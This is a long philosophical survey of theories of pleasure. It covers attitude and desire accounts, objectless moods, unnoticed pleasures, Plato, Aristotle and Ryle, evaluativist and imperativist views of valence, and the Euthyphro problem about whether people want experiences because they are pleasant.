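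One reply is that the reluctant exerciser is pleased only because exercise is healthy, which would make the pleasure extrinsic. That works for many people at the gym. But a woman who has recovered from a long paralysis might be pleased for its own sake that she is running, and still not enjoy the run. Feldman could then say that she takes pleasure in the fact that she is running, but not in the fact that her legs and lungs feel as they do. This is plausible for running, where the sensations are hard to ignore, but less plausible for chess, since a player may fail to enjoy a game without disliking any particular sensation.

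Feldman might instead hold that the pleased exerciser is really taking pleasure in the fact that she is thinking about her exercise. As the review points out, this misdescribes what pleases her, which is the exercise. This answer also undermines Feldman's method, because he introduced the attitude by relying on people's ordinary sense of what they are pleased about.

If Feldman does let people take pleasure directly in activities, he can distinguish enjoying a ride from being pleased that one is riding. But then it is less clear that he is describing a single attitude. Beliefs always have something true or false as their object, and a ride is neither. People can also be pleased about distant things, such as a friend's comfort or a holiday ten years ago, whereas they can enjoy only their own present sensations. A father may be delighted that his daughter is having a massage, but he doesn't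 enjoy the massage. Feldman's definition correctly excludes this case, because it applies only to the person having the sensation. But it doesn't explain why the same attitude counts as enjoyment in her case and not in his.

*Pleasure* offers a way to restore the unity. Being pleased about a fact might consist in enjoying the activity of thinking about it. Anscombe would then enjoy riding, reflecting, or both. But this makes activities the basic objects of pleasure and brings the theory close to Aristotle's, which doesn't need a special attitude.

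### Moods about nothing

Buscicchi and van der Deijl argue that some pleasures involve no attitude. An attitude must be about something, so if every pleasure depends on an attitude, every pleasure must have an object. Their counterexample is Emily, who has been feeling down during a spell of gloomy weather, although nothing is especially wrong, and wakes up cheerful one Saturday. Her mood is pleasant, but it doesn't seem to be about anything.

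In support, they point out that if someone says they have a belief but answers "nothing" when asked what they believe, the answer makes no sense, whereas it is ordinary to be cheerful about nothing. They also distinguish what a mood is about from what causes it. A good night's sleep may have cheered Emily up without her being cheerful *about* having slept. They agree that her mood may lead her to enjoy particular things more, such as a bath after work, but the mood was already pleasant before the bath.

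Feldman is trying to say what all pleasure is, so he can't treat moods as a minor exception. Moods also aren't minor, since according to *Pleasure*, people's ordinary background mood and small departures from it matter more in total to how good their lives feel than intense episodes do.

However, people who say they are cheerful about nothing may mean that they are cheerful about nothing in particular. The most common reply to the objection is that moods have very general objects. Emily might be pleased with her life, or with how things are. Feldman gave a related answer in 2010 about a man who seems to be depressed about nothing. He thought such a man takes displeasure in particular things, such as being stuck in traffic, and in higher-order facts, such as how much displeasure he is taking in things. Similarly, Emily might be pleased with the light through the curtains, with the quiet, and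 with being so easily pleased.

But these seem to be effects of Emily's good mood rather than the mood itself. The philosopher Mauro Rossi observes that if she is cheerful about her life as a whole, we would also expect her to be able to recognise this when somebody suggests it. Angela Mendelovici adds that representing the world as a whole is a rather sophisticated thing to require for a good mood, which even a six-month-old can have.

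Heathwood has suggested that in such cases people have attitudes towards their own affective state. On this view, Emily favours feeling the way she does. That seems better than saying she has views about the universe, since the object of her attitude, her own feeling, is certainly present. But it implies that her mood feels like something, and a felt-quality theorist will say that this feeling was already pleasant.

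Buscicchi and van der Deijl think pleasure is even less likely to have an object in certain kinds of meditation. Some experienced meditators report intense bliss in a state of mental silence, without thoughts or wants. If these reports are right, the meditators have pleasure without the beliefs that Feldman's theory requires. There is also some physiological evidence. Hinterberger and colleagues recorded meditators' brain activity in 2014 and took the results for a state they call "thoughtless emptiness" to suggest that the brain was representing less than usual.

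The recordings can't show that it was representing nothing, so the case rests mainly on the reports. Buscicchi and van der Deijl argue that practised meditators probably introspect better than most people, and that it would be dogmatic to declare their experience impossible. This is a fair point, but felt-quality theorists often answer the heterogeneity problem by saying that people can overlook what is in their own experience, and a meditator might overlook a faint liking for the silence. Buscicchi and van der Deijl's argument is therefore strong against a theory that requires beliefs about one's sensations, but weaker against one like Parfit's, which appeals to a simple liking that could be directed at the calm itself.

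*Pleasure* suggests that we could instead keep most of Feldman's attitude but drop the requirement that it have an object. Pleasure would then be a welcoming stance that people usually take towards something, but that sometimes occurs without an object. The entry supports this with experiments in which people saw a photograph of a smiling face, without being aware of it, and then liked a drink more. Presumably the face produced a positive response, which the brain then attributed to the drink. If so, the response existed before it had the drink as its object. It may not have been pleasure at that stage, though, because the participants weren't aware of any response until they tasted the drink. A stance that needs no object is also hard to distinguish from a feeling.

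### Pleasures and discomforts nobody notices

Haybron describes living with a refrigerator that whines because of a bad bearing. After a while the owner stops noticing the noise. When the compressor cuts out, there is a glorious silence, and the owner realises that the noise had been "fouling" the experience of the whole morning. Oliver Sacks reported a similar case involving pleasure. A patient who had lost his sense of smell after a head injury said he had never given it a thought, but that smells had been "a rich unconscious background to everything else" and his world was much poorer without them.

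Bramble uses these cases against every attitude account. He argues that if the owner was entirely unaware of the noise, the owner can't have had an attitude towards it, yet the noise was unpleasant. This objection applies to Heathwood's account as much as Feldman's, because the desire in Heathwood's definition must be about the very sensation that is occurring, and so requires acquaintance with it.

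Bramble later added that such cases are very common. At any moment people may be getting hundreds of faint pleasures from colours, the tone of a familiar voice, a breeze on the cheek or a clear head, along with vague aches and background worries. An attitude theorist must say that people have an attitude towards each of these, and Bramble finds it incredible that the unconscious mind keeps track of so much.

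Heathwood (2018), in *Unconscious Pleasures and Attitudinal Theories of Pleasure*, accepts that the noise was unpleasant and the smells pleasant, but denies that anyone was completely unaware of them. The owner didn't believe that the refrigerator was whining, and might have listened for the noise and still been unsure, but noticed when it stopped. Heathwood argues that to notice a change in one's experience, one must have had some awareness of how it was before. He calls this weak awareness and thinks it is enough for an attitude. If the noise was spoiling the owner's experience, it must have been bothering the owner, and being bothered by something involves having an attitude towards it.

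Noticing that a sensation has stopped is a test for weak awareness rather than a definition of it. Heathwood imagines someone whose consciousness depends on a noisy machine. If the machine stopped, this person would lose consciousness and so wouldn't notice the silence, but they may still be weakly aware of the noise while it runs. When people wouldn't notice a sensation stopping and there is no such special explanation, he is tempted to conclude that they never experienced it.

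Bramble replies that the owner may have noticed only a pleasant sense of relief, and inferred from it that something unpleasant had been going on. This seems slightly strained, since noticing a sudden silence normally means noticing that a sound has stopped. He more plausibly suggests that the owner may have first become aware of the noise right when it began to change, just as someone walking into a café may first notice a favourite song when it is fading out. A fading noise could surely attract attention that a steady one did not, although the café example doesn't quite fit, because the person wasn't hearing the song earlier.

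Bramble also denies that whatever fouls an experience must bother the person who has it. In his view, to foul an experience is just to be unpleasant, so Heathwood can't infer that what fouls an experience bothers the person without assuming that unpleasantness involves an attitude. Fanciullo agrees that Heathwood's argument mostly restates Heathwood's own view. This criticism is right, though Heathwood needs the argument less than it may appear. If weak awareness is enough to make the noise part of the owner's experience, Bramble has to explain why the owner couldn't dislike it.

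The faint pleasures are a bigger problem for Heathwood. Most people wouldn't notice if one of hundreds of them stopped, so many of these pleasures seem to fail his test. He can deny that the ones that fail are part of anyone's experience. Such a denial is plausible for a patch of colour at the edge of vision, but less plausible for stress, which Haybron says people sometimes discover only from its physical symptoms.

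Feldman (2018), in *Unconscious Pleasures and Pains*, by contrast, denies that the cases involve unnoticed pleasures or pains. Fanciullo quotes his three-phase account of the refrigerator. At first the noise affects the owner's ears and perhaps the auditory nerves, but is not part of the owner's conscious experience. As the compressor slows, the change in sound attracts the owner's attention, and the owner takes displeasure in it. Finally the noise stops, and the owner may take pleasure in the silence. On this account, the owner never has an unpleasant experience without being aware of it. Feldman finds unconscious pain during the first phase no more believable than intense pain in an anaesthetised patient.

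Bramble answers that Feldman leaves the relief unexplained, since people don't usually feel relieved unless something unpleasant has just ended. Fanciullo adds that Feldman invented the displeasure in the second phase, because the owner in Haybron's example notices only the silence. Feldman could reply that silence is sometimes pleasant in itself, but this doesn't explain why the owner feels the morning had been worse than it seemed.

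Discussing Sacks's patient, Feldman asks readers to imagine a life whose only pleasures are smells that the person never notices. He thinks nobody would be impressed by the claim that this was a very good life, and concludes that the smells aren't the sort of thing hedonists mean by pleasure. But Bramble and Fanciullo both point out that the smells might improve the life a little without making it a very good one.

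An attitude theorist could also appeal to what people *would* want if they were fully aware of their experience. On this view, the noise is unpleasant because its owner would then want it to stop. Bramble objects that some pleasures, such as being pleasantly spaced out, may be hazy by nature, so that full awareness would change or destroy them. If so, the attitudes people would have under full awareness would be towards a different experience.

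### Unnoticed pleasures as dispositions

Fanciullo agrees with Feldman that the noise isn't unpleasant while nobody notices it, but tries to explain why it seems unpleasant. He distinguishes occurrent unpleasantness, which people are experiencing, from dispositional unpleasantness, which is a readiness to experience it. Someone with a large project due tomorrow feels terrible whenever they think about how much remains, but the feeling goes away when they become absorbed in one part of the work. They are still stressed, in the sense that the bad feeling will return as soon as they stop concentrating, but they aren't experiencing anything unpleasant at the moment.

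Fanciullo explains the refrigerator case the same way. The owner is averse to the noise and would be annoyed if they thought about it, so it is a constant threat even when it causes no discomfort. The relief comes from noticing that something they are averse to has gone, much as people feel relieved to find that they haven't missed a flight. Fanciullo therefore separates aversion from positive desire, which leads to joy when people get what they want and disappointment when they don't. On this view, sensory pleasure involves a positive desire for the sensation, and unpleasantness involves an aversion to it.

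This explains the relief better than Feldman does, and it requires no attitudes towards hundreds of unnoticed sensations. But it fits the stressed worker better than the refrigerator's owner. Fanciullo says that people in a dispositionally unpleasant state believe they are getting what they are averse to. The worker does believe that the project is unfinished. Haybron's owner doesn't know that the refrigerator is whining and, as Heathwood notes, might even listen for the noise and deny hearing it, so thinking about the noise may not have annoyed the owner. Fanciullo could drop the belief and say only that the noise would be unpleasant if the owner managed to hear it. But then a patient under anaesthetic, who would be in agony on waking, seems to be in a dispositionally unpleasant state too. Fanciullo has to deny this, because he says that the owner's experience seems worse than the patient's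 in that only the owner is disposed to experience unpleasantness.

A dispute about consciousness underlies all this. The philosopher Ned Block argues that there can be something it is like to be in a state even if the person can't use it in reasoning or in guiding action. If he is right, the noise could have been part of what the owner's morning was like even though the owner couldn't form beliefs about it, or perhaps desires. Fanciullo notes that Block's view remains controversial and that the opposite view suits attitude theorists well.

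Fanciullo's proposal also implies that the unnoticed smells did not in themselves make the life of Sacks's patient better. Fanciullo accepts this, because the patient is now disappointed whenever he misses a smell and will have fewer conscious pleasures in future, which is enough to make his world seem poorer. The patient himself thought that the smells had been enriching his life all along, but he said so only after losing them, when he had begun to pay attention to what they had been like.

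## Pleasure as activity, awareness of improvement, or evaluation

When Sacks's patient lost the ability to smell, his world became poorer. Plato and Aristotle would have expected this, because both explained pleasure by how well a living thing is doing. Later philosophers have kept the link between pleasure and things going well, but many locate it within experience itself, holding that a pleasant experience presents something as good. None of these theories is based on a feeling that all pleasures share. But their defenders have to define "going well" or "good" without mentioning pleasure, which has proved difficult.

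### Plato and the return to health

Plato began with eating and drinking, which restore what a hungry or thirsty body lacks. As Wolfsdorf reads him, pleasure requires both the restoration and the person's sense that it is happening. If the restoration is too slow or slight to notice, there is no pleasure. If a person has the same sense without being restored, Plato calls the result a pseudo-pleasure. *Pleasure* puts more weight on the awareness, and takes Plato to mean that pleasure is sensing one's return from a deficiency to a naturally healthy state.

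Many pleasures don't follow any felt lack. People can enjoy smelling jasmine, for example, without having longed for it. Plato observed in the *Philebus* that people may enjoy looking, listening, smelling and learning without any distress or desire beforehand. He explained this by saying that people can lack something without noticing. Someone who learns something previously lacked that knowledge, but the lack didn't hurt, and they notice only when it is filled. Plato called such pleasures "pure" because they aren't mixed with pain. In the *Republic* he also allowed for restorations of parts of the soul. On this account, all pleasures are awareness of an improvement, and they differ because the improvements differ.

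Later philosophers have held similar views. Spinoza defined pleasure as a passage to greater perfection. The contemporary philosopher Timothy Schroeder thinks displeasure represents one's desires as less satisfied, on balance, than one expected.

Some deficiencies may go unnoticed, as when people don't realise they have been short of company until a friend turns up. It is harder to say what the walker was short of before smelling the jasmine. If the only evidence of a deficiency is that the smell was pleasant, the deficiency doesn't explain the pleasure. Plato's pseudo-pleasures are awkward too. An artificially sweetened drink supplies no sugar, so its sweetness may signal a restoration that isn't taking place, but people who like the drink surely enjoy it.

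On Plato's theory, a being that lacked nothing could never improve and so would never feel pleasure. He accepted this and thought the best life, a divine life of perfect and unchanging knowledge, would contain no pleasure. Epicurus held that the highest pleasure is freedom from pain, which involves no improvement. The contentment people feel after a good dinner seems to support Epicurus, since they are no longer satisfying their hunger.

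### Aristotle and unimpeded activity

Aristotle came to reject the restoration theory. Someone who enjoys a view or works through a proof is using an ability they already have, not recovering from anything. Wolfsdorf translates Aristotle's word for this, *energeia*, as "activation", and compares it to waking a computer from sleep mode. In the *Eudemian Ethics*, pleasure is the unimpeded activation of a capacity in its natural state. The capacity may be perceptual, intellectual, or a trait of character. It has to be in good order, and the circumstances have to let it work fully. For example, good eyes can't see in the dark, and just people can't fully exercise their justice when nothing calls for it.

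Wolfsdorf takes the tenth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics* to give Aristotle's final view, that pleasure is an aspect of the activation that completes it, rather than the activation itself. An earlier passage in the same work suggests that this aspect may be the spirit in which a person acts. Someone who holds back from bodily indulgence and enjoys doing so is moderate, whereas someone who also holds back but is upset by it is self-indulgent.

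If pleasure belongs to activities in this way, pleasures should differ in kind as activities do. Aristotle argued that they do, because each activity's own pleasure strengthens that activity and interferes with others. People who enjoy geometry keep at it, but they may lose track of a proof when a favourite song comes on next door. The pleasures of geometry and music are alike in that each involves a living thing's capacity working well. Aristotle also ranked pleasures by the worth of the capacities and their objects, with intellectual contemplation at the top.

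The most damaging counterexample concerns bad smells, and *Pleasure* develops it from an objection by John Stuart Mill. Aristotle's theory implies that, other things being equal, the more precise and informative of two perceptions is the more pleasant. But a person with an excellent nose suffers more from the smell of a blocked drain than a person with a cold does, even though the excellent nose is healthy, unimpeded and picks up the smell very sharply.

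Aristotle could reply that the activity also needs a fine object, and that a drain isn't one. But if a fine smell is one that is pleasant to smell, his explanation is circular. If it is one that a healthy nose can detect clearly, the smell of a drain counts as fine too. His conditions don't seem necessary either, since people enjoy lazing about without fully using any of their capacities.

The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi has studied people's reports of "flow", or engaged absorption in what they are doing. According to *Pleasure*, these studies give some support to a connection between flow and enjoyment, but may also give some reason to doubt that the two are the same.

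### Ryle's absorption

Ryle kept Aristotle's emphasis on activity but dropped the biology. On Ryle's view, gardening with pleasure is gardening wholeheartedly. The gardener is inclined to do just this, has no contrary inclination, and isn't distracted by other activities or by feelings of any kind. Ryle understood all this in terms of dispositions, tendencies to behave in certain ways under certain conditions, as glass tends to break when dropped. The gardener's enjoyment consists in tendencies such as to keep gardening if left alone and to resent being interrupted by a phone call.

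Ryle found it hard to say which kind of attention he meant. He compared enjoyment to the way blotting paper absorbs ink and friendly troops occupy a town. By Wolfsdorf's account, he admitted that he couldn't get beyond these comparisons. The second comparison shows the difficulty, because hostile troops can occupy a town just as thoroughly, and a toothache can absorb a person completely. The troops are friendly because the townspeople welcome them, so the pleasure seems to lie in the welcome rather than the occupation. Ryle can exclude the toothache because its sufferer is strongly inclined to be rid of it. But then the inclinations distinguish pleasure from mere absorption, which makes his theory more like the desire account.

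From the late 1950s to the mid-1970s, philosophers argued about whether pleasure is a disposition or an episode. The debate then stopped, and Wolfsdorf suggests that the decline of behaviourism, which had made talk of inner episodes seem unscientific, may be the reason. Recent writers assume that pleasure is something that occurs. (Fanciullo's dispositional unpleasantness is no exception, because it relies on the very episodes that Ryle denied.)

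Justin Gosling gave a better reason for abandoning Ryle's view. In 1969 he argued that the literature Ryle inspired had neglected the central cases of pleasure, positive emotions and moods. A supporter who hears that their side has won feels elated at that moment, and may not be doing anything in particular. Gosling concluded that being pleased in this way is, loosely speaking, a feeling after all. He thought people extend the idea of pleasure from such cases to activities that please them at the time or cause them to be pleased later.

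### Feelings that present something as good

After failing to find a quality common to all pleasures, Sidgwick defined pleasure as a feeling that the person having it apprehends as desirable at the time. "Desirable" here means worth desiring, not merely desired. *Pleasure* explains that, on this definition, an experience is pleasant to the extent that the way it feels by itself gives a reason to want it. The sting of alcohol on a wound doesn't count as pleasant, because it is worth having only for its supposed effects. Sunbathing and cold beer can both be pleasant even if they feel entirely different, because they share a kind of value.

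But it seems doubtful that a nursing baby, who presumably feels pleasure, can apprehend anything as desirable. Adults' evaluations don't always match their pleasures either. A person who believes that all bodily pleasure is sinful may enjoy a bath while thinking it undesirable, and Smuts found watching *Scenes from a Marriage* crushing but thought the experience well worth having. Sidgwick can answer that the first person condemns the bath for what it means or leads to, not for how it feels. That answer doesn't help with Smuts, who seems to have valued the sadness itself.

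Bennett Helm thinks the evaluation is part of the feeling, and calls pleasures and pains "felt evaluations". Something strikes a person as good or bad, holding their attention and motivating them, without their having to make a judgement. But a single twinge counts as an evaluation only as part of a larger pattern. Someone who cares about a garden worries during a drought, is relieved when it rains and is angry when a dog digs up the beds. Each response makes sense given the others. Similarly, Helm thinks bodily pain makes sense only given a background concern for the body's integrity. This would explain how pleasure and pain can give people reasons to act, which Anscombe thought no momentary feeling could do.

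*Pleasure* tests Helm's account on those who seem to lack the pattern of concerns it requires. A kitten with a bruised limb hurts, and an infant enjoys nursing, though neither has had time to develop a large set of concerns. A terminally ill patient may have lost such concerns and want only a quick natural death. If pain depends on concern for the body, this patient's pain should fade as the concern does. It should even be pleasant on balance, since it signals that the desired death is near, and the patient should not need morphine. Helm accepts something close to this. He revives a Stoic claim about the sage under torture, and holds that a person's writhing and screaming don't show that they are in pain if they lack the right pattern of concerns.

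Helm could say that the infant has concerns, since it cries when hurt and calms down when held, and that the patient presumably still cares about lying comfortably. This is reasonable, but it reduces these concerns to little more than a tendency to be hurt by injuries and soothed by comforts, which can hardly explain why injuries hurt. The account also seems to predict that every improvement in mood comes with a broad change in attitudes. That may be true of recovery from depression, but it isn't very plausible when someone enjoys the smell of jasmine.

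### Experiences that represent things as good or bad

Several philosophers have tried to treat pleasure as a kind of evaluation without requiring a large pattern of concerns. They rely on the idea that experiences have content, meaning that experiences represent things as being a certain way. For example, a visual experience may represent a red tomato on the table, and it is inaccurate if no tomato is there.

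Bain, in *Evaluativist Accounts of Pain's Unpleasantness*, explains unpleasant pain in two steps. A pain in the toe is an experience that represents the toe as being in a certain condition, such as being damaged. The pain is unpleasant if the experience also represents that condition as bad for the person. Brian Cutter and Michael Tye defended the same view, called evaluativism, in 2011. The badness in question belongs to the condition of the toe, not to the experience. If morphine leaves someone with a pain that no longer bothers them, the first part of the content remains and the second has gone. (Pain asymbolia, a rare disorder, seems to be a similar case.)

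Evaluativists can explain why some pains are more unpleasant than others, because an injury can feel more or less bad, much as a wall can look more or less bright. Bain also thinks the view explains how pain motivates action. Someone who sees a wide boulder won't walk round it unless they want to get past, but someone whose hand is in painfully hot water seems to need no further desire to take it out. The pain also makes the movement reasonable from that person's point of view, whereas a full magma chamber only explains why a volcano erupts.

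On this view, a pleasant experience likewise represents something as good for the person who has it. Eating a peach, smelling the sea and hearing of a win can then feel very different, because each experience represents something different, but all of them represent it as good. Carruthers, who defends evaluativism about pleasantness and unpleasantness in general, thinks that this goodness and badness is non-conceptual and comes in rough magnitudes, which makes it easier to believe that infants and animals can represent it.

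Cutter and Tye explain this badness in terms of harm. A bodily condition is bad for someone if it is apt to impede the functions for which their body evolved. This avoids defining badness in terms of unpleasantness, but Bain describes a problem with it. The same cut is worse for a person in a place full of bacteria than in a clean one, but it would hurt just as much in either. This suggests that the cut itself causes the pain and that its badness plays no part in causing it. Cutter and Tye reply that such cuts hurt *because* they were harmful to our ancestors. That seems a fair answer for cuts, and perhaps for the pleasure of eating peaches, but it is less clear which biological function reading a detective story helps.

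Other evaluativists could say that a condition is bad for someone if it frustrates one of their desires. This brings back much of the desire account, although the experience must still represent the condition as bad. Or they could say that a condition is bad if it tends to cause unpleasant pain, but most avoid this because it looks circular.

In one of two counterexamples in *Valence*, Barlassina describes a kind doctor and a sadistic doctor looking at a patient's terrible neck injury. Both see it as bad, but the sight is unpleasant for the kind doctor and delightful for the sadist. This example works against a view about badness in general. But Bain's version concerns what is bad *for the person having the experience*, so he can say that the sadist sees something bad for the patient and good for himself.

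The other case is a bigger problem for evaluativism. Someone bites into a hot pepper and runs to the fridge for milk, even though they know their mouth isn't damaged. An evaluativist can compare this to a visual illusion in which two lines look unequal even to people who know they are the same length. But people who know about the illusion don't act as if the lines were unequal, whereas the person who bit the pepper still drinks the milk.

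### Experiences with the content of a command

Imperativists think that evaluativists have chosen the wrong kind of content. Barlassina and Khan Hayward (2019), in *More of me! Less of me!*, introduce the difference with two sentences, "Ben is closing the door" and "Ben, close the door!" The first is true or false, and people who accept it form a belief. The second is neither true nor false, but Ben can carry it out or not, and accepting it motivates him to close the door. Imperativists hold that some mental states, like the second sentence, function to get something done rather than to describe anything.

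Manolo Martínez applied this to unpleasant pain in 2011. Suppose George has his hand under scalding water. On Martínez's view, part of George's experience represents a burning disturbance in the hand, which gives the pain its burning quality. Another part has the content of a command to make the disturbance stop, which makes the pain unpleasant. The pleasure of eating chocolate similarly involves a command to get more chocolate.

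Barlassina and Khan Hayward think such commands are about the wrong thing. Mild hunger seems to have the content "eat something", but it is often neither pleasant nor unpleasant. Misery is very unpleasant, but a depressed person who lies in bed all day may have no urge to act on the world. Martínez could reply that misery has the content "don't do anything", but depressed people generally report that their urges have disappeared, not that a stronger urge is holding them back. It is also unclear which commands go with pleasure, since the same action satisfies both the positive-sounding "put something in your stomach" and the negative-sounding "stop having an empty stomach".

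Their own proposal, reflexive imperativism, is that the command is about the experience it belongs to. An unpleasant experience has the content "less of this experience", and a pleasant one has the content "more of this experience". George's pain is a single state with two parts, one representing the burning in his hand and the other directing him to have less of the whole experience. This view can explain misery without a command about the world, and it counts mild hunger as neutral because mild hunger includes no command about itself.

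This also gives them an answer to the heterogeneity problem. All pleasures include the same kind of command and differ in everything else. Strictly, each command is about a different experience, namely the one that contains it, but Barlassina and Khan Hayward compare this to two women who each say "I am French". Each is talking about herself, but in a sense they say the same thing.

Barlassina and Khan Hayward hold that the shared command makes all pleasures feel good in the same way. This won't convince someone who finds no likeness between the pleasures of a bath and a beer. But they offer an account of what the likeness consists in, which Smuts and Moen don't.

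However, the command "More of this experience" seems wrong for some of the same pleasures that posed problems for Brandt's view, such as the pleasure of completing an onerous task and that of Perry's walker, who enjoyed a scent without lingering. Barlassina and Khan Hayward can reply that the command is present but too weak to have any effect, or that other motives outweigh it. This is believable for a faint scent, but less so for someone overjoyed to have handed in a thesis.

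It is also unclear why such commands would exist. Barlassina and Khan Hayward suggest that a state might have the content of a command if its biological function is to bring about what the command demands. But it isn't obvious what an animal gains from a state whose function is to produce less of itself, when the animal could just have urges to eat, flee and scratch. Barlassina later admitted to still being puzzled by this.

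### Why anyone takes a painkiller

The main objection to evaluativism is known as "killing the messenger". *Transparency About Painkillers* explains that evaluativism has a good account of why people look after their shins when they hurt. But if the pain is only information that something bad is happening in the shin, it is hard to see why they should want to take an aspirin, which relieves the pain but does nothing for the bruise. Benbaji notes the irony that taking a painkiller, a perfectly rational act, then looks as irrational as shooting a messenger for bringing bad news.

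Bain (2017), in *Why Take Painkillers?*, separates the question of what is bad about being in pain from the question of what moves people to stop it. The first question is difficult because experiences don't usually have the properties they represent. The experience of seeing a red cube isn't itself red or cubical, so it's unclear why an experience that represents something bad should itself be bad. Similarly, being seriously ill is bad, but correctly believing that you are seriously ill doesn't seem to be a further misfortune, apart from the worry it causes.

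One way out is Martínez's view that pain is bad only because of its effects, specifically because it interferes with people's plans. Bain replies with a story about Stan, who calmly expects to die within minutes and is walking barefoot along a beach at sunset. In one version, he steps on a sharp stone, which causes a brief, intense pain but no injury or distress. The pain distracts him, and he misses the moment when the sun disappears. In the other, a rustle in the bushes distracts him instead, and he misses the same moment. The first version seems slightly worse for Stan, although the effects are the same. This is enough to show that evaluativists need a better answer.

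Cutter and Tye propose that unpleasantness is bad for people because they want not to have it. Bain doubts this because of an imaginary woman called Strangelove, who wants her intensely unpleasant pain for its own sake. The proposal implies that the unpleasantness would be good for her. Babies are a more ordinary difficulty, because their pains are surely bad for them even though they probably can't have desires about their own experiences.

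Bain prefers to say that unpleasant pain is bad because it is a *perception* of something bad. Seeing a red cube differs from judging that there is one, because the person who sees it seems to encounter the cube and its colour. Similarly, people in pain seem to encounter the bad state of their bodies, whereas people who believe they are ill merely think that something is wrong. Bain says this difference matters because it is the difference between how perceptions and judgements feel, which everyone who explains feeling by content has to account for. He thinks people take an aspirin just because they want to be rid of the unpleasantness.

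This deals fairly well with the comparison between pain and belief. Bain concedes that it doesn't explain what is bad about encountering something bad, but he points out that his opponents don't explain why frustrated desires are bad either. His answer about motivation may also have a drawback. *Transparency About Painkillers* argues that evaluativists' explanations of such behaviour conflict with the thesis that experience is transparent, meaning that people who attend to it find only what it represents. Kinakin used the same idea against desire theorists.

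Reflexive imperativists have a much shorter answer to the question about motivation. If the pain has the content "less of this experience", taking a painkiller is a way of complying. They have more difficulty explaining why it is *reasonable* to comply, because a command to have less of an experience doesn't show that anything is wrong with the experience. Bain observes that a child may command someone to stand up without giving them any inclination to do so, and that people who obey a police officer usually have some further motive, such as not wanting to be arrested.

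### Whether all valence has the same content

Evaluativists and imperativists disagree about the content of pleasant experiences, but they generally agree that all pleasant experiences share the same content. Barlassina summarises three reasons from Carruthers for thinking that valence is uniform. A single brain network seems to underlie the valence of very different experiences. Paracetamol affects both physical pain and the pain of social rejection. And people can choose between unlike pleasures, such as a meal and a book, as if they were comparing amounts of one thing. Barlassina and Khan Hayward add that when people describe how two pleasures differ, they mention only things like where each is felt and which sense is involved. This claim is doubtful, since people also call one pleasure cosy and another thrilling, and these words may well describe different ways of feeling good.

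*Pleasantness of a Different Kind* (Walicki 2026) argues that there are different kinds of valence, with different contents. The paper won an undergraduate prize and its view isn't established, but it challenges what both camps have mostly assumed, that valence is uniform. Walicki responds to three arguments for uniformity, then uses complex emotions to argue against it. According to Temple University's *Livingstone Undergraduate Research Award in the Humanities*, he was influenced by psychologists who distinguish "micro-valences", roughly the values of the separate appraisals in an emotion, from "macro-valences", roughly the value of the emotion as a whole.

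Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013), in *Levels of Valence*, describe a theory of this type. People appraise whether an event is pleasant, whether it helps their goals, how much power they have, whether it fits their view of themselves and whether it is morally good. Each appraisal brings its own kind of valence. Someone who gets a promotion by betraying a friend may feel good about the job and bad about the betrayal. Shuman and colleagues think their approach fits such mixed feelings well.

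Mixed feelings alone don't show that valence has several contents. An evaluativist can say that the promoted person represents the job as good and the betrayal as bad, in the same sense of "good" and "bad". To refute this, Walicki would have to show that helping one's goals and being morally right enter into the pleasantness itself, not just into the rest of the emotion. But people's ability to compare different pleasures doesn't refute Walicki, because shoppers can compare prices in euros and yen if they know the exchange rate.

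If Walicki is right, evaluativists and imperativists can no longer say that pleasures are alike because they share the same content. They would have to explain why several different contents all count as pleasant, just as Labukt has to explain why several different tones do. They might answer that the separate appraisals combine into one overall valence, but then they would need to show that this valence has a single content of its own.

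## Whether we want experiences because they are pleasant

People who book a massage usually say they want it because it will be pleasant, and its pleasantness does seem to explain the desire, whatever pleasantness consists in. The desire account seems to reverse this explanation, since it holds that the sensations are pleasant because the person having the massage wants to be feeling them. If both explanations are about the same desire, they can't both be right, because a desire can't explain itself.

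Philosophers call this a Euthyphro problem, after the Plato dialogue in which Socrates asks Euthyphro whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them (retold in Mawson's *The Euthyphro Dilemma*). The usual modern version is about God and goodness. If God wills things because they are good, they must be good independently of God's will. But if they are good because God wills them, God could apparently have made cruelty good.

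The choice about pleasure is similar. If people want massages because they are pleasant, something other than the wanting must make them pleasant. If the wanting makes them pleasant, then any sensation, however awful it seems to us, would have been pleasant if people had wanted it for its own sake.

### Wanting beforehand and wanting at the time

Smuts thinks the desire account gets the explanation backwards. Rachels (2000), in *Is unpleasantness intrinsic to unpleasant experiences?*, also rejects it, arguing that unpleasantness belongs to the experience itself. In a passage Heathwood quotes, Rachels argues that people want an unpleasant experience to end because it is unpleasant. On the desire account, he says, this means they want it to end because they want it to end, "which is nonsense".

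Heathwood replies that the two desires occur at different times. When someone at a bar says they want a beer because it will taste pleasant, they are explaining a desire they have before drinking. On his account, they want the beer now because they will want the taste while they are tasting it. The drinker might well deny meaning this, but Heathwood points out that people can talk about something without knowing it. If Frege was right that numbers are sets, anyone who talks about numbers is talking about sets.

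A similar reply works for Rachels's example, although the person in it is already having the experience. Wanting a headache to end is a desire about the next few minutes, while on Heathwood's account the headache is unpleasant because the person wants not to be feeling it *now*. What Rachels calls nonsense therefore makes sense, since someone can want the headache to be over soon because they are averse to it now and expect to remain so.

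The desire about the present is harder to deal with. If we ask people why they want not to be feeling the headache now, most will say that it feels horrible, and they don't seem to be repeating themselves. Heathwood accepts that his answer is the less intuitive one, but thinks this is only a modest problem. People who believe that God's approval makes acts right must accept that an attack by the serial killer Ted Bundy would have been permissible if God had approved of it, whereas desire theorists need only accept that if Zoe hadn't wanted to be tasting her peach, the taste wouldn't have been pleasant.

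The claim about Zoe sounds harmless, but felt-quality theorists can accept it too, since if she hadn't wanted the taste, this would probably have been because it wasn't pleasant. In the Bundy case, Heathwood insists that we hold everything fixed except God's approval. If we do the same for Zoe, we must imagine the peach tasting and feeling exactly the same to her, with only her desire gone. It is much less obvious that the taste would then stop being pleasant, though this is still easier to accept than the claim about Bundy.

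Heathwood also thinks the alternatives are worse, because they treat pleasantness either as a basic property that nobody can explain or as a kind of value. He notes that Feldman's theory has the same problem as his own, since it implies that sensations are pleasant because people like them. A desire theorist could instead say that in a headache, only the combination of the sensation and the desire for it to stop is unpleasant. People could then want to be out of this combined state because it is unpleasant. But they would still have to want the sensation itself to stop for some other reason, or for no reason.

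### Whether it is an accident that people seek pleasure

Felt-quality theorists can say, as people ordinarily do, that people want the massage because it feels good. They then have to explain why people want what feels good. J. N. Findlay argued in 1961 that if pleasure were a peculiar quality of experience, as loudness and sweetness are, it would be "a gross, empirical accident" that people uniformly seek it. He found this absurd, and thought it was in some sense trivially true that people want pleasure.

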